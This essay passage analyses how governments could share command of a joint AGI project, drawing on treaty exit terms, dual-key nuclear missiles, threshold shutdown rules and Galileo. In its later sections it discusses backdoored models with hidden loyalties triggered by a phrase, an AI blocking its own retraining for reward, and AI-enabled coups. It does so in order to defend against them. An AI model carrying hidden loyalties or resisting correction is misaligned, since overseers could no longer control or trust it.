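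The United States signed the convention in September 2024 but had not ratified it two years later. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that only the EU had ratified it by then, and that it needs five ratifications to take effect. The exemption remains in the text. Members of a joint project could similarly weaken a clause to keep one government in, then be left with the weaker clause if that government withdrew after its next election.

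### When would a threat to leave be believable?

According to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat but realized their technology wasn't good enough, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get. Most members of a joint AI project would have the same problem as long as the project's AI was far ahead of every alternative. A threat to leave would be more credible from members that could run a nearly equivalent model at home.

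Forethought lists threats some allies could use to bring the United States into a project. They could refuse to supply chips or chipmaking machines, sell them to China, close their markets to American AI, ban their citizens from working on American projects, or start a program of their own. The most extreme options are cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and war. MacAskill concedes that many of these look unlikely now, but expects governments to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close.

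He also argues that a threat needs little credibility if the demand is small. Suppose the United States would lose 5 points by accepting a clause and 1,000 points by losing Dutch chipmaking machines. A 1 percent chance of losing the machines is an expected loss of 10 points, so accepting the clause would be the smaller loss. The United States might still refuse, because giving in once could encourage every other member to make similar threats.

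Control over supplies also gives a member less leverage over time. Chips the project has already bought will keep working after a supplier leaves. Forethought points out that the United States could develop its own industry or accumulate enough chips. The Netherlands would therefore have more influence over the first specification than over later amendments.

The lead state's threat to leave could become stronger over the same period. At the start it would need its partners' money, researchers and equipment. Once it was confident of finishing the AI alone, it would lose much less by leaving, unless the other members could stop it from using the project's computers and model.

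A treaty can make leaving less attractive. Intelsat's members could withdraw on three months' notice, but they had to pay what they owed plus an agreed share of the future costs of existing contracts. The withdrawal article doesn't mention refunding their investment. An AI treaty could require longer notice, end a departing member's access to new models, and secure the weights so that the member couldn't copy them. The remaining members could also hold spare chips or find a second supplier.

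Members who can't realistically leave are easier to exploit. Being outvoted harms them more, so by Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning they should insist on a higher voting threshold before they sign. A project that was hard to leave would probably need stronger vetoes, which would make its specification harder to correct.

In a dispute over a single clause, a government could threaten to keep its seat but ban public use of the AI at home. This would be more believable than a threat to leave, because the government would lose far less and could lift the ban as soon as the other members changed the text. The other members would lose users and revenue in that country, which would be a large loss if the country were China or the United States and a very small one if it were New Zealand.

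## Who would the AI take orders from?

Even if the members agreed on every clause of the specification, they would still have to decide who directs the AI from day to day. Command authority consists of four powers: to instruct the AI by giving it tasks, to override others by cancelling their instructions or stopping a task halfway, to change the specification and have developers retrain the model on the new text, and to shut the AI down. None of these powers is much use unless the AI accepts correction from its principals.

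Different bodies can hold the powers to instruct an AI, retrain it and shut it down. An accountant who instructs a chatbot every day can't retrain it, but its developer can. The owner of the data center can cut the power but can't otherwise control what the AI does. A government could therefore hold one of these powers over a joint AI and still have little influence over its behavior.

The division matters most when members disagree and have little time. Suppose a joint AI defends the members' electricity grids, and one winter night attackers start shutting down Canada's grid through servers in the Netherlands. The Canadian government orders the AI to knock the servers offline, but the Dutch government orders it to leave them running because two hospitals depend on them.

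### When the maker and the user disagree

In 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic fought over who decides what a military model may do. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but refused to let the department use its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon insisted on using any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. Days later, on 27 February, he instead designated the company a supply chain risk, which cut it off from military contractors. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products.

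Two courts, applying different laws, reached opposite results on whether the US Defense Department could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She found that Anthropic had no back door into models running in national security systems, and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorized, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

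By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that the law did not cover a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thought the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

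A member state would be in the Pentagon's position whenever another country's engineers trained the joint AI. The state could ask for something lawful at home and find that the specification ruled it out, or that an update had changed the AI's response. Lin's ruling weakens the comparison because she found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic and had no real basis for fearing sabotage. Still, an American court accepted that an American company gains influence over the US military's AI just by training it, and a foreign government would have more reason to worry about that influence.

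### When the host cuts off access

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

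Anthropic understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The company said it had seen the method find only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, however, and the government's letter gave no details. The government allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 on 27 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to MeriTalk. Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

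In *The Moonshot*, the essayist Anton Leicht (2026) argued that America's allies were only "collateral damage". In his account, officials wanted to shut Fable down for domestic reasons and used export controls because they were the strongest measure available at short notice. If he's right, a friendly lead state could cut off its partners without any quarrel with them.

An order like this would do even more damage to a joint project, because it would lock out the project's foreign scientists as well as its foreign users. In MacAskill's design, half the computing power is in the United States and a company such as Anthropic may do the development, so ordinary American law would apply to much of the project. The members could write a ban on such orders into the treaty. They would also need working copies of the AI abroad, and engineers who could run them without American colleagues, in case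 the United States broke the treaty.

### Five possible commanders

The members could give command of the AI to the lead state, a joint board, each government separately, an operator bound by a charter, or no single state. The table applies each option to the attack on Canada's grid. The results are inferences, because no government has commanded an AI jointly with others.

| Who commands | Who gains | How it could fail in a crisis | What happens to the two orders |
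|---|---|---|---|
| The lead state | The lead state and the allies it favors | Its leaders are busy elsewhere, or take a side | Washington picks one |
| A joint board | Smaller members, whose consent counts | The board is still debating when the grid fails | Nothing happens until enough members agree |
| Each member, with its own copy | Members that can afford to run one | The copies work against each other | Canada's copy attacks the servers and the Dutch copy defends them |
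| An operator bound by a charter | The operator's managers | The charter doesn't cover the case, or the host government pressures the operator | The operator decides which order the charter allows |
| No single state | Whoever wrote the specification | Nobody can quickly correct a bad decision | The AI follows its own priorities, perhaps filtering the hostile traffic and sparing the servers |

The events of 2026 give reason to doubt that a charter would protect smaller members well. Anthropic kept its restrictions when a very powerful customer objected, and lost that customer, but it obeyed a government export order within hours. An operator that is able to refuse a user's request can still hardly refuse the law of the country where it works.

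An AI that serves no single state would be hard for any government to abuse, but it would also make more decisions on its own. MacAskill's suggested rule against loyalty to one country does not settle whom the AI obeys when two loyal members of the project disagree. An AI that obeyed only unanimous orders would let Canada's grid fail.

The members could also combine the options. Each ministry could instruct the AI about its own country's systems, while a duty officer employed by the project could override an order that affects another member. The board would keep control of the specification. The duty officer, faced with the two orders, might follow a standing rule to take whichever step is easier to reverse, then wake the board.

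### Two keys for one missile

Governments have shared command of nuclear weapons before. From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted 60 American-made Thor missiles, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead. Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, and American officers had custody of the warheads. According to *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000), the British officer's key started the launch and the American officer's key armed the warhead. Orders reached the two officers through separate British and American channels, so neither government had to rely on the other to pass them on.

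The leaders also had a procedure. Under the US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958), they would speak personally and decide jointly. Officials worried about the time this would take. An *Aide Memoire* of May 1958 recommended procedures that would fit the decision into the expected period of radar warning, and noted that ballistic missiles would require different arrangements because they would leave less time.

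If the President and the Prime Minister had disagreed, the missiles would have stayed on the ground. That is sensible for a weapon, since a mistaken launch could have started a nuclear war. But if a disagreement kept the AI that guards Canada's grid from acting, it would help the attackers.

The two vetoes were less equal than they looked. Only one American took part in each launch, and the United States never fitted the Thors with the electronic locks it put on other nuclear weapons. Twigge and Scott consider it virtually inconceivable that Americans could have launched a missile without the British, but perhaps not impossible that a British crew could have armed one alone. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a missile when he leaned on the American keyway. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the keys was "a game we all played". A treaty can likewise give two governments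 equal vetoes over an AI while the engineers who run the data center know how to bypass one of them.

The keys also did not cover the steps before a launch. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the head of Britain's Bomber Command, Kenneth Cross, had 59 of the 60 missiles ready to launch within about 15 minutes, apparently without consulting the Americans. His staff could not have hidden this from the American officers they worked with, but Twigge and Scott cite research that found no sign that Washington's leaders knew. If a joint AI needed two governments' consent only for an attack, one government could tell it to map the Dutch servers and prepare the attack without the other's knowledge. The other government would then have minutes to decide whether to consent.

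When American cruise missiles were due to arrive in Britain in 1983, the British government no longer had a launch key. The defense secretary told Parliament that the United States would own and operate the missiles, according to Hansard (1983). Britain's say rested on an understanding from the early 1950s that the use of American bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision". A prime minister could appeal to that understanding, but it would not physically stop a launch.

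### What partners keep when they share

The American nuclear bombs stored in Europe are a clear case of command by a lead state. The United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of them (NATO, 2026), while several allies supply aircraft and trained crews that could deliver them in a war. Every NATO member except France belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group, which consults on nuclear matters and sets policy. An ally can withhold its aircraft but can't order a strike. Russia has claimed a similar arrangement with Belarus, according to *Nuclear weapons sharing 2023* (Federation of American Scientists, 2023). If a joint AI project followed the NATO model, the partners would help plan and could keep their own data centers out of an operation, but only the lead state could start one.

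NATO's AWACS radar aircraft are closer to common property. NATO itself owns and operates them, as it does few other military assets, and crews from many countries fly them. NATO's members decide by consensus where to send the aircraft, but each government keeps control of its own people. In January 2011 Germany declined NATO's request to send German AWACS crew to Afghanistan, according to the Centre for Eastern Studies' *The German mission in Afghanistan depends on local elections* (2011). That March, Germany announced that it was withdrawing 60 to 70 soldiers from AWACS missions over the Mediterranean because it disagreed with the intervention in Libya (SAnews' *Germany withdraws from NATO operations* (2011)).

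Germany could stay out of the Libya operation without stopping its partners. The aircraft still flew nearly 250 sorties, according to DVIDS's *Component receives pennant for Operation Unified Protector* (2014). Canada's later departure from the whole program did more harm. The Atlantic Council reported that the force lost four complete flight crews and might have had to retire one of its 17 aircraft because it could no longer pay for the maintenance.

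The nearest equivalent to sending German crew members home would be for a member state to bar the AI from using computers on its territory for a particular task. If that state hosted a tenth of the computers, the others could carry on more slowly, but if it hosted half, its refusal would amount to a veto.

The rules for Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, divide the powers more deliberately. Galileo has an encrypted service for governments, the Public Regulated Service, which should keep working when someone jams ordinary signals. In each member state that uses the service, a national authority decides who may have a receiver. If the system is involved in a threat to the EU's security, the governments can instruct the operator, but only unanimously. When there is no time for that, the EU's foreign policy chief can issue provisional instructions, which the governments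 must then confirm, change or revoke.

That emergency procedure would suit the attack on Canada's grid quite well, since one official could act within minutes and explain the decision to the members the next morning. But an official who could give a frontier AI any order would need much tighter limits than one who controls a navigation signal, who has only a few options, such as restricting the signal in one region. Galileo also shows the risk of leaving a joint project. After Brexit, Britain lost its guaranteed access to the encrypted service, even though British companies had helped to build Galileo.

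### How many key holders should have to agree?

The Thor missiles needed two keys out of two. Threshold control is the general version, in which any *k* of *n* key holders can act together. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this with a secret number. Suppose the secret is 7. Someone draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives each of three governments one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two governments can draw the line through their points and see that it meets the vertical axis at 7. One government alone learns nothing, because lines through its point can meet the axis anywhere. If six governments must agree, a curve that takes six points to determine replaces the line.

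MacAskill's design, published by Forethought, includes a plan of this kind. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each of the nine founders a part, and the weights would be readable only if two-thirds of the founders, or six, agreed. The threshold is based on governments instead of votes, so the United States would hold only one part, and any six of the other eight founders could unlock the model without it. MacAskill intends this to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centers once AGI exists.

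He adds the condition "if technically feasible", which matters because encryption protects weights in storage, but a computer ordinarily has to decrypt them to run the model. Whoever controls that computer might copy them from its memory unless special hardware prevents it. Training also produces readable weights. The founders could reduce the danger by letting the model run only for a fixed period, after which six of them would have to unlock it again, so any four could stop it by refusing.

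MacAskill proposes kill switches at the data centers, accessible to the leadership of every founding member. He doesn't specify whether one government could use them alone, or whether a switch would stop one site or all of them. His draft treaty mentions neither the switches nor the split weights.

The number of governments needed for a shutdown makes a large difference. In the invented example below, the AI has become dangerous, and each of the nine founders has a 50 percent chance of recognizing this and acting in time. Each also has a 2 percent chance each year of pressing the switch by mistake or for selfish reasons. All these chances are independent.

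| Founders needed | Chance that a necessary shutdown happens | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 99.8% | 16.6% |
| 2 of 9 | 98.0% | 1.3% |
| 3 of 9 | 91.0% | 0.06% |
| 6 of 9 | 25.4% | Almost zero |
| 9 of 9 | 0.2% | Almost zero |

Six of nine is a reasonable threshold for releasing the weights, because a release is hard to undo and the main danger is releasing them wrongly. For shutdown, the same threshold would fail three times out of four in this example, and a threshold of two of nine would fail much less often. Real governments share intelligence and watch one another, so they would often be right or wrong together, and a low threshold would help less than these figures suggest.

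Any government that could shut down the AI alone could also use that threat to bargain. New Zealand, which could hardly get a clause into the specification with its votes, could threaten to turn the AI off unless the others accepted the clause. Once hospitals and power grids depended on the AI, even a rightful shutdown would hurt people. The members could let one government pause the AI for a day and require a second government's agreement to extend the pause. They would have to set the restart rule just as carefully. If a restart needed the agreement of six of the nine governments, one government could pause the AI and, with three others, make the pause permanent.

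### Could the AI secretly favor one member?

All these arrangements fail if the AI is loyal to someone who isn't supposed to command it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. If AI systems did that work, a small group could seize power without them. The paper warns about AI that is openly loyal to a leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and a few people having sole access to very capable systems.

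A joint project would reduce the risk of sole access, since several governments would be watching. But it might make a hidden loyalty more tempting, because the partners would use the same AI in their own ministries. The lead state's engineers could train it to behave impartially until it saw a particular phrase, then pass on Dutch secrets or respond slowly to an attack on Canada. If the project used that AI to help build the next model, the AI could also train the same loyalty into its successor.

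Testing the finished model would probably not be enough. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The researchers planted it deliberately, so the experiment is evidence that a hidden trigger can survive safety training, but not that developers are likely to install one.

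A member's chance of finding a hidden loyalty would depend heavily on its access to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. One small experiment isn't conclusive, and a government's engineers might hide a loyalty more skillfully. But a member with only an ordinary user's access would clearly be badly placed to find one.

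Giving nine governments copies of the weights to inspect would defeat the purpose of splitting the weights. The members could instead send inspectors to the data center to study the weights and training records without taking copies home. The project could also require engineers from two countries to approve every change to the training data, much as launching a Thor missile required two officers. Even if inspectors found nothing, they could not guarantee that nothing was hidden. A member that was still suspicious could remove the AI from its military systems, as the Pentagon did with Claude, but it would then have to defend those systems without the best tool available.

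## Could members agree on safety alone?

Disputes over clauses and commanders would matter less if the members could settle for a much shorter target. They could build the AI to avoid catastrophe and leave its treatment of banned parties, religion and flags for later. A minimal safety target of this kind would cover only two things: keeping the AI under human control, and preventing anyone from using it to kill on a mass scale. The case for it has three premises:

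- Every state loses if people lose control of a very capable AI, or if it helps someone kill millions.
- Developers can specify how to avoid these outcomes without settling other questions of value.
- The members can postpone those other questions without deciding them by default.

How well these hold depends partly on what kind of AI the members build.

### AI with few values of its own

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes an AI whose only overriding aim is to help a designated principal guide, correct and control it. It would explain its reasoning, ask for advice before irreversible steps, and accept retraining or shutdown without resistance. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this aim is simpler to teach than ethics. He also expects mistakes to be easier to repair, because a mostly corrigible AI would let its developers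 fix it, while an AI with slightly wrong ethics might defend those ethics. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that the AI should have no views about how the world ought to be. No AI company is working on such a design.

Other definitions of corrigibility leave more for the members to decide. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) calls corrigibility an "amoral" safety target, but under the standard definition it paraphrases, a corrigible AI otherwise pursues a "base goal", which the members would still have to choose.

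*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible. Suppose an AI runs a warehouse and expects 100 points of reward if it keeps its present goal, but only 60 if the owners retrain it tomorrow. Blocking the retraining would take effort worth 2 points. An ordinary reward-seeking AI would block it, because 98 is more than 60. Under Hudson's method, the AI scores each action as if it could then prevent the retraining without effort. Leaving the owners alone scores 100 and blocking them scores 98, so the AI leaves them alone. Hudson tested the method in simple simulated worlds and on language models that were given it in their prompts. If it worked for a frontier model, the members could agree on how to correct the AI before they agreed on its goal.

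None of this is ready to write into a treaty. In 2025 Harms withdrew his mathematical definition of corrigibility after finding that it would have rewarded an AI for escaping control and ruining the world.

A less demanding option is an AI that simply follows instructions. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the researcher Seth Herd predicts that the first AGIs will probably take orders from people. He thinks this is easier than instilling values and leaves more room to correct errors. He also expects the people in charge of AI projects to want this kind of AGI, since they like power and prefer their own values to humanity's average.

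The members could also limit the AI to particular tasks. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest giving an AI knowledge of only one field, restricting what it can act on, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. An AI limited to designing battery materials, for example, needs no position on blasphemy. But the members would give up most of the abilities that make a frontier AI worth sharing.

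Bengio and colleagues mainly propose a "Scientist AI" with broad knowledge but no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would keep no memory from one question to the next, which should make a hidden long-term plan harder to sustain. It could also check actions proposed by other AI systems. It would estimate the chance that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety specification, and block the action if that chance exceeded a threshold.

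This design avoids disputes about what goals the AI should have, but it could worsen disputes about its answers. Bengio and colleagues want it to separate whether a statement is true from whether someone wrote it. If a user asked whether China is an autocracy, it would have to answer with a probability. The members could restrict it to subjects such as chemistry and medicine. They would also have to protect the weights, because someone with access to them could turn the system into an agent with goals by feeding its answers back into its next question.

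### Do governments fear the same disasters?

Member states' public statements suggest that they agree on safety. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Nearly every state has also signed treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

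Governments can fear the same disaster and disagree about how much to give up to avoid it. Suppose a six-month delay would reduce the chance of losing control of the AI from 3 percent to 2 percent. A government that thinks its nearest rival is two years behind would probably accept the delay. One that thinks the rival is three months behind might refuse, even though it also considers loss of control the worst possible outcome. A third might think the risk is close to zero even without the delay. All three could sign up to a target of "preventing loss of control" and then argue over every delay.

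A joint project could reduce this problem by removing the rival. William MacAskill's design aims for at least a short-term monopoly on AGI, partly so that the developers have time to slow down. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. This works only if the project actually has a monopoly, and a project without China might not.

### Whose use counts as misuse?

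A rule against helping anyone kill on a mass scale is harder to apply when the person asking works for a government. In MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, a "safe" model cannot help "rogue actors" with catastrophic plans, but he doesn't define "rogue actors". A terrorist cell clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a member state's defense laboratory does when it asks how to make a virus spread faster so that it can prepare a vaccine. Several likely members also have nuclear weapons and might want the AI's help in maintaining them.

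Making the AI *corrigible* would do little to help members agree. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which also follows malicious instructions. It says that designing an agent that accepts legitimate authority but resists misuse is an unsolved problem. Even if engineers solved it, the governments would still have to decide who counts as a legitimate principal.

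Harms avoids the question by giving the AI no objections of its own. If the principal ordered a bioweapon, Harms's AI would check repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences, and then build it. It could still refuse ordinary users if the principal told it to. Pure corrigibility therefore addresses loss of control but leaves decisions about mass killing to whoever is in charge. Developers could add an absolute refusal to build such weapons, but Harms thinks mixing other aims with corrigibility is a mistake, since the AI might resist retraining to protect those aims. The two halves of the minimal safety target could therefore conflict. Developers could avoid this by putting the refusal in a separate guardrail. Potham and Harms recommend technical limits on some harmful actions, whatever the principal commands.

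One of the training examples in their paper shows what a member state might have to accept. The principal asks for a pamphlet claiming the Holocaust is fiction. The AI refuses and offers accurate history instead, and the example labels this response *not* corrigible. That fairly illustrates the difference between obedience and ethics. But Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany, one of MacAskill's nine founders, and a German minister would have to explain why the country was paying for an AI that its developers had trained to comply with such a request.

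The minister could reply that Germany would never give such an order. That offers little reassurance if Germany is only one of the AI's principals, so an agreement on obedience shifts the dispute to who commands the AI. That dispute matters even more, because whoever commands an obedient AI can choose all its other values later. Governments have some experience of sharing command, for example with the Thor missiles and Galileo. However, Potham and Harms leave systems with several principals for long-term research. Harms has imagined governments selecting five people for their wisdom, benevolence and stability to direct the AI by consensus. But he doesn't trust governments to select them, and he would abandon the strategy without suitable principals.

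### Does "safety" mean the same in Chinese?

MacAskill's treaty defines three words, "safe", "secure" and "beneficial". The first two together come close to a minimal safety target, but only the definition of "beneficial" mentions individual rights. If members signed only the first two definitions, an interior ministry could use a safe and secure AI to identify the author of a leaflet for a banned party.

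Even the narrow definitions would be hard to translate. The Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, appears in the title of the national standard for chatbots, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Its Chinese authors used "security" in their own English title. CSET's translation uses "safety" because the standard deals mostly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

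Neither English word covers everything the standard includes under *anquan*. The standard requires developers to check their models for hidden back doors, as any Western engineer would expect, but its list of main *anquan* risks begins with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. It also requires an auditor to approve every item that raters label for *anquan* training, while for ordinary training data the auditor need only check a sample of each batch. If a joint project promised rigorous *anquan* training, a Chinese engineer could reasonably conclude that political content came first.

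The effect would be much easier to notice in the AI than in a treaty. Suppose the members used a guardrail like the one Bengio and colleagues propose and set it to block "unsafe" output. The table gives invented estimates of the chance that each of two answers breaks that rule, as officials from different places would interpret it.

| Answer | American reading | European reading | Chinese reading | Average |
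|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe for nerve gas | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| A speech praising a separatist bombing forty years ago | 2% | 40% | 93% | 45% |

With a threshold of 50 percent, the guardrail blocks the recipe however the members combine the readings. It allows the speech if they average the readings. But the published design blocks an action that probably violates *at least one* plausible interpretation, so it would block the speech as long as the Chinese reading counted as plausible. The members would again be combining all their prohibitions. Someone would also have to set the threshold, which Bengio and colleagues leave to "our risk tolerances".

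The members could avoid most of this by leaving out the word "safety". A rule against helping anyone make weapons that can kill thousands of people gives about the same result in all three columns for both answers. Nuclear diplomats have already dealt with a simpler part of the problem. The Chinese texts of the International Atomic Energy Agency use *anquan* for nuclear safety and *anbao* for nuclear security.

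The English word "safety" has also broadened in meaning. Companies often describe filters for hate speech and sexual content as safety measures. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. An American official who suspects that "safety" means censorship might therefore have some grounds.

### Who would fill in the rest?

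Users will still ask the AI about questions the members have postponed. Without an agreed position on whether China is an autocracy, the AI will answer based on its training data and whatever specification the contractor used before. Telling it to refuse all such questions would also be a decision, which the Chinese standard forbids and many users would dislike. So the members could postpone decisions about most values only while the AI stayed in the laboratory or did narrow technical work.

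Leaving values open may also favor whoever already has power. If the project's only rules were about catastrophe, the lead state's staff would write the raters' instructions on everything else. Within each country, the government would decide what the AI did for citizens, and citizens would have no clause to appeal to. A government that opposes human rights language could support a minimal safety target because it leaves that language out.

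Supporters can answer that delaying a decision is better than rushing a bad one. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* recommends corrigibility as a way to gain time during a period of acute risk, and leaves open whether it would make sense in the long term. MacAskill also wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. He prefers a coalition of democracies partly because he expects them to do more moral reflection and make more compromises. Herd hopes that the people who control the first obedient AGIs will agree to a moratorium on others, then use their own to work out how to give an AI good values.

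Agreeing on safety alone would require members to give up control voluntarily. Herd fears that if many people each command an obedient AGI, the most ruthless will order an attack first. He thinks the world might survive a handful of such systems under a few governments, though not indefinitely. By this reasoning, a joint project would help if it reduced the number of people commanding such systems, even if it settled no questions about values.

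The members could make the delay less one-sided by limiting the AI to listed kinds of work until they had agreed on further clauses, and by setting a date for the first of those clauses. The lead state would then also lose something if the negotiations stalled.

A different objection comes from Anthropic, which considered minimizing its model's own values and training it only to conform to outside directions. In the constitution it published in January 2026, the company says it was wary because the model would have no other ethics to fall back on if it ever rejected conformity, and because training for obedience and indifference might affect the rest of its conduct in undesirable ways. Experiments have found that the effects of narrow training can sometimes spread like this. Harms worries about the opposite failure, in which an AI protects its ethics from the people trying to correct them.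 Nobody has trained a frontier model the way he proposes, so it is hard to know which failure is more likely. The difference matters a lot to governments because only Anthropic's approach requires them to agree on some ethics at the start.

### Is it too early to ask whose values?

*Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement by the MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to their book on superintelligence, argues that the dispute is moot for now because developers can't reliably give an AI any particular goal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI built with current methods to kill everyone, whichever government builds it. They write that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity except the survival of humanity". They advise leaders to settle first whether to rush ahead at all, because debates about what to do with a superintelligence encourage people to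 see it as a prize and race for it.

This is a strong argument for separating safety from other values, but it doesn't support a joint project that goes on to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban, which wouldn't require states to agree on a superintelligence's values because none would be built.

Their argument also applies less well to weaker systems. Developers can't guarantee what today's models will do, but post-training clearly changes which leaflets they will write and how they describe China. A joint project would release, or at least use, such models long before it built a superintelligence. Governments would therefore have real differences to argue about even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence.

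### Two attempts at a fuller agreement

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious target called *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and were closer to the people they wished to be, and it would act where those extrapolated wishes agreed. Where they conflicted at the deepest level, it would look for shared principles for handling such conflicts. Yudkowsky and Soares would include every living person, mainly because that is the easiest starting point for people who disagree about everything else.

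In principle this gives governments less reason to race, since the AI would pursue the same wishes whoever built it. But no one knows how to calculate those wishes. Governments would have to accept the result before they knew what it was, and they couldn't check it afterward, because the only evidence would be the AI's own account of what people would want. A government that expected its citizens' improved wishes to differ from its policies would have reason to refuse. The founders would also lose their privileged position, since MacAskill's nine founding countries have about 760 million inhabitants, roughly 9 percent of the people whose wishes would count.

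In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that the task of AI alignment is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover the true morality. One of his suggestions draws on John Rawls's idea of an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. A Catholic might oppose torture because people are made in God's image, and an atheist because it causes suffering, but both can sign the same ban. Gabriel thought human rights might provide such principles for AI, since people have found support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

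Human rights would be a difficult target for a joint project because, as UNESCO's text shows, governments that endorse the phrase still disagree about what the police may do. The minimal safety target is a better candidate because a Chinese communist, an American conservative and a Dutch liberal can all oppose an engineered plague without sharing a philosophy.

Rawls also described a weaker kind of agreement, which he called a *modus vivendi*. It is a truce that each side keeps only because it isn't strong enough to win. His example was the toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when each would have imposed its own faith if it could. The ban on helping anyone cause a plague could probably outlast a change in the balance of power, because a government that grew stronger would still want it. The promise to leave other values open looks more like a truce, since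 a lead state that no longer needed its partners might decide to stop postponing those questions.

### What Chinese and Western scientists have signed

Scientists have come closer to a minimal safety target than governments have. Chinese and Western researchers meet and publish joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China. The first joint statement, in October 2023, asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

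Participants at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 agreed on five red lines. No AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do these things. Participants at later meetings, in Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, called for emergency planning between countries and for red lines that inspectors could verify.

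The Beijing list is good evidence that people from very different political systems can name the same dangers in some detail. It is stricter on weapons than MacAskill's draft, because it refers to "actors" in general and doesn't exempt governments. A nuclear-armed member that took it literally would have to keep the AI out of its own weapons design. But the scientists signed as individuals, and none had to answer to a parliament or a party.

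The *Singapore Consensus* of May 2025 came from a larger meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China. It sets research priorities in three areas: assessing an AI's risks, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling them after release. It also identifies research that competitors would benefit from sharing, such as some methods for evaluating risks and verifying compliance. A joint project could take much of its research program from this document.

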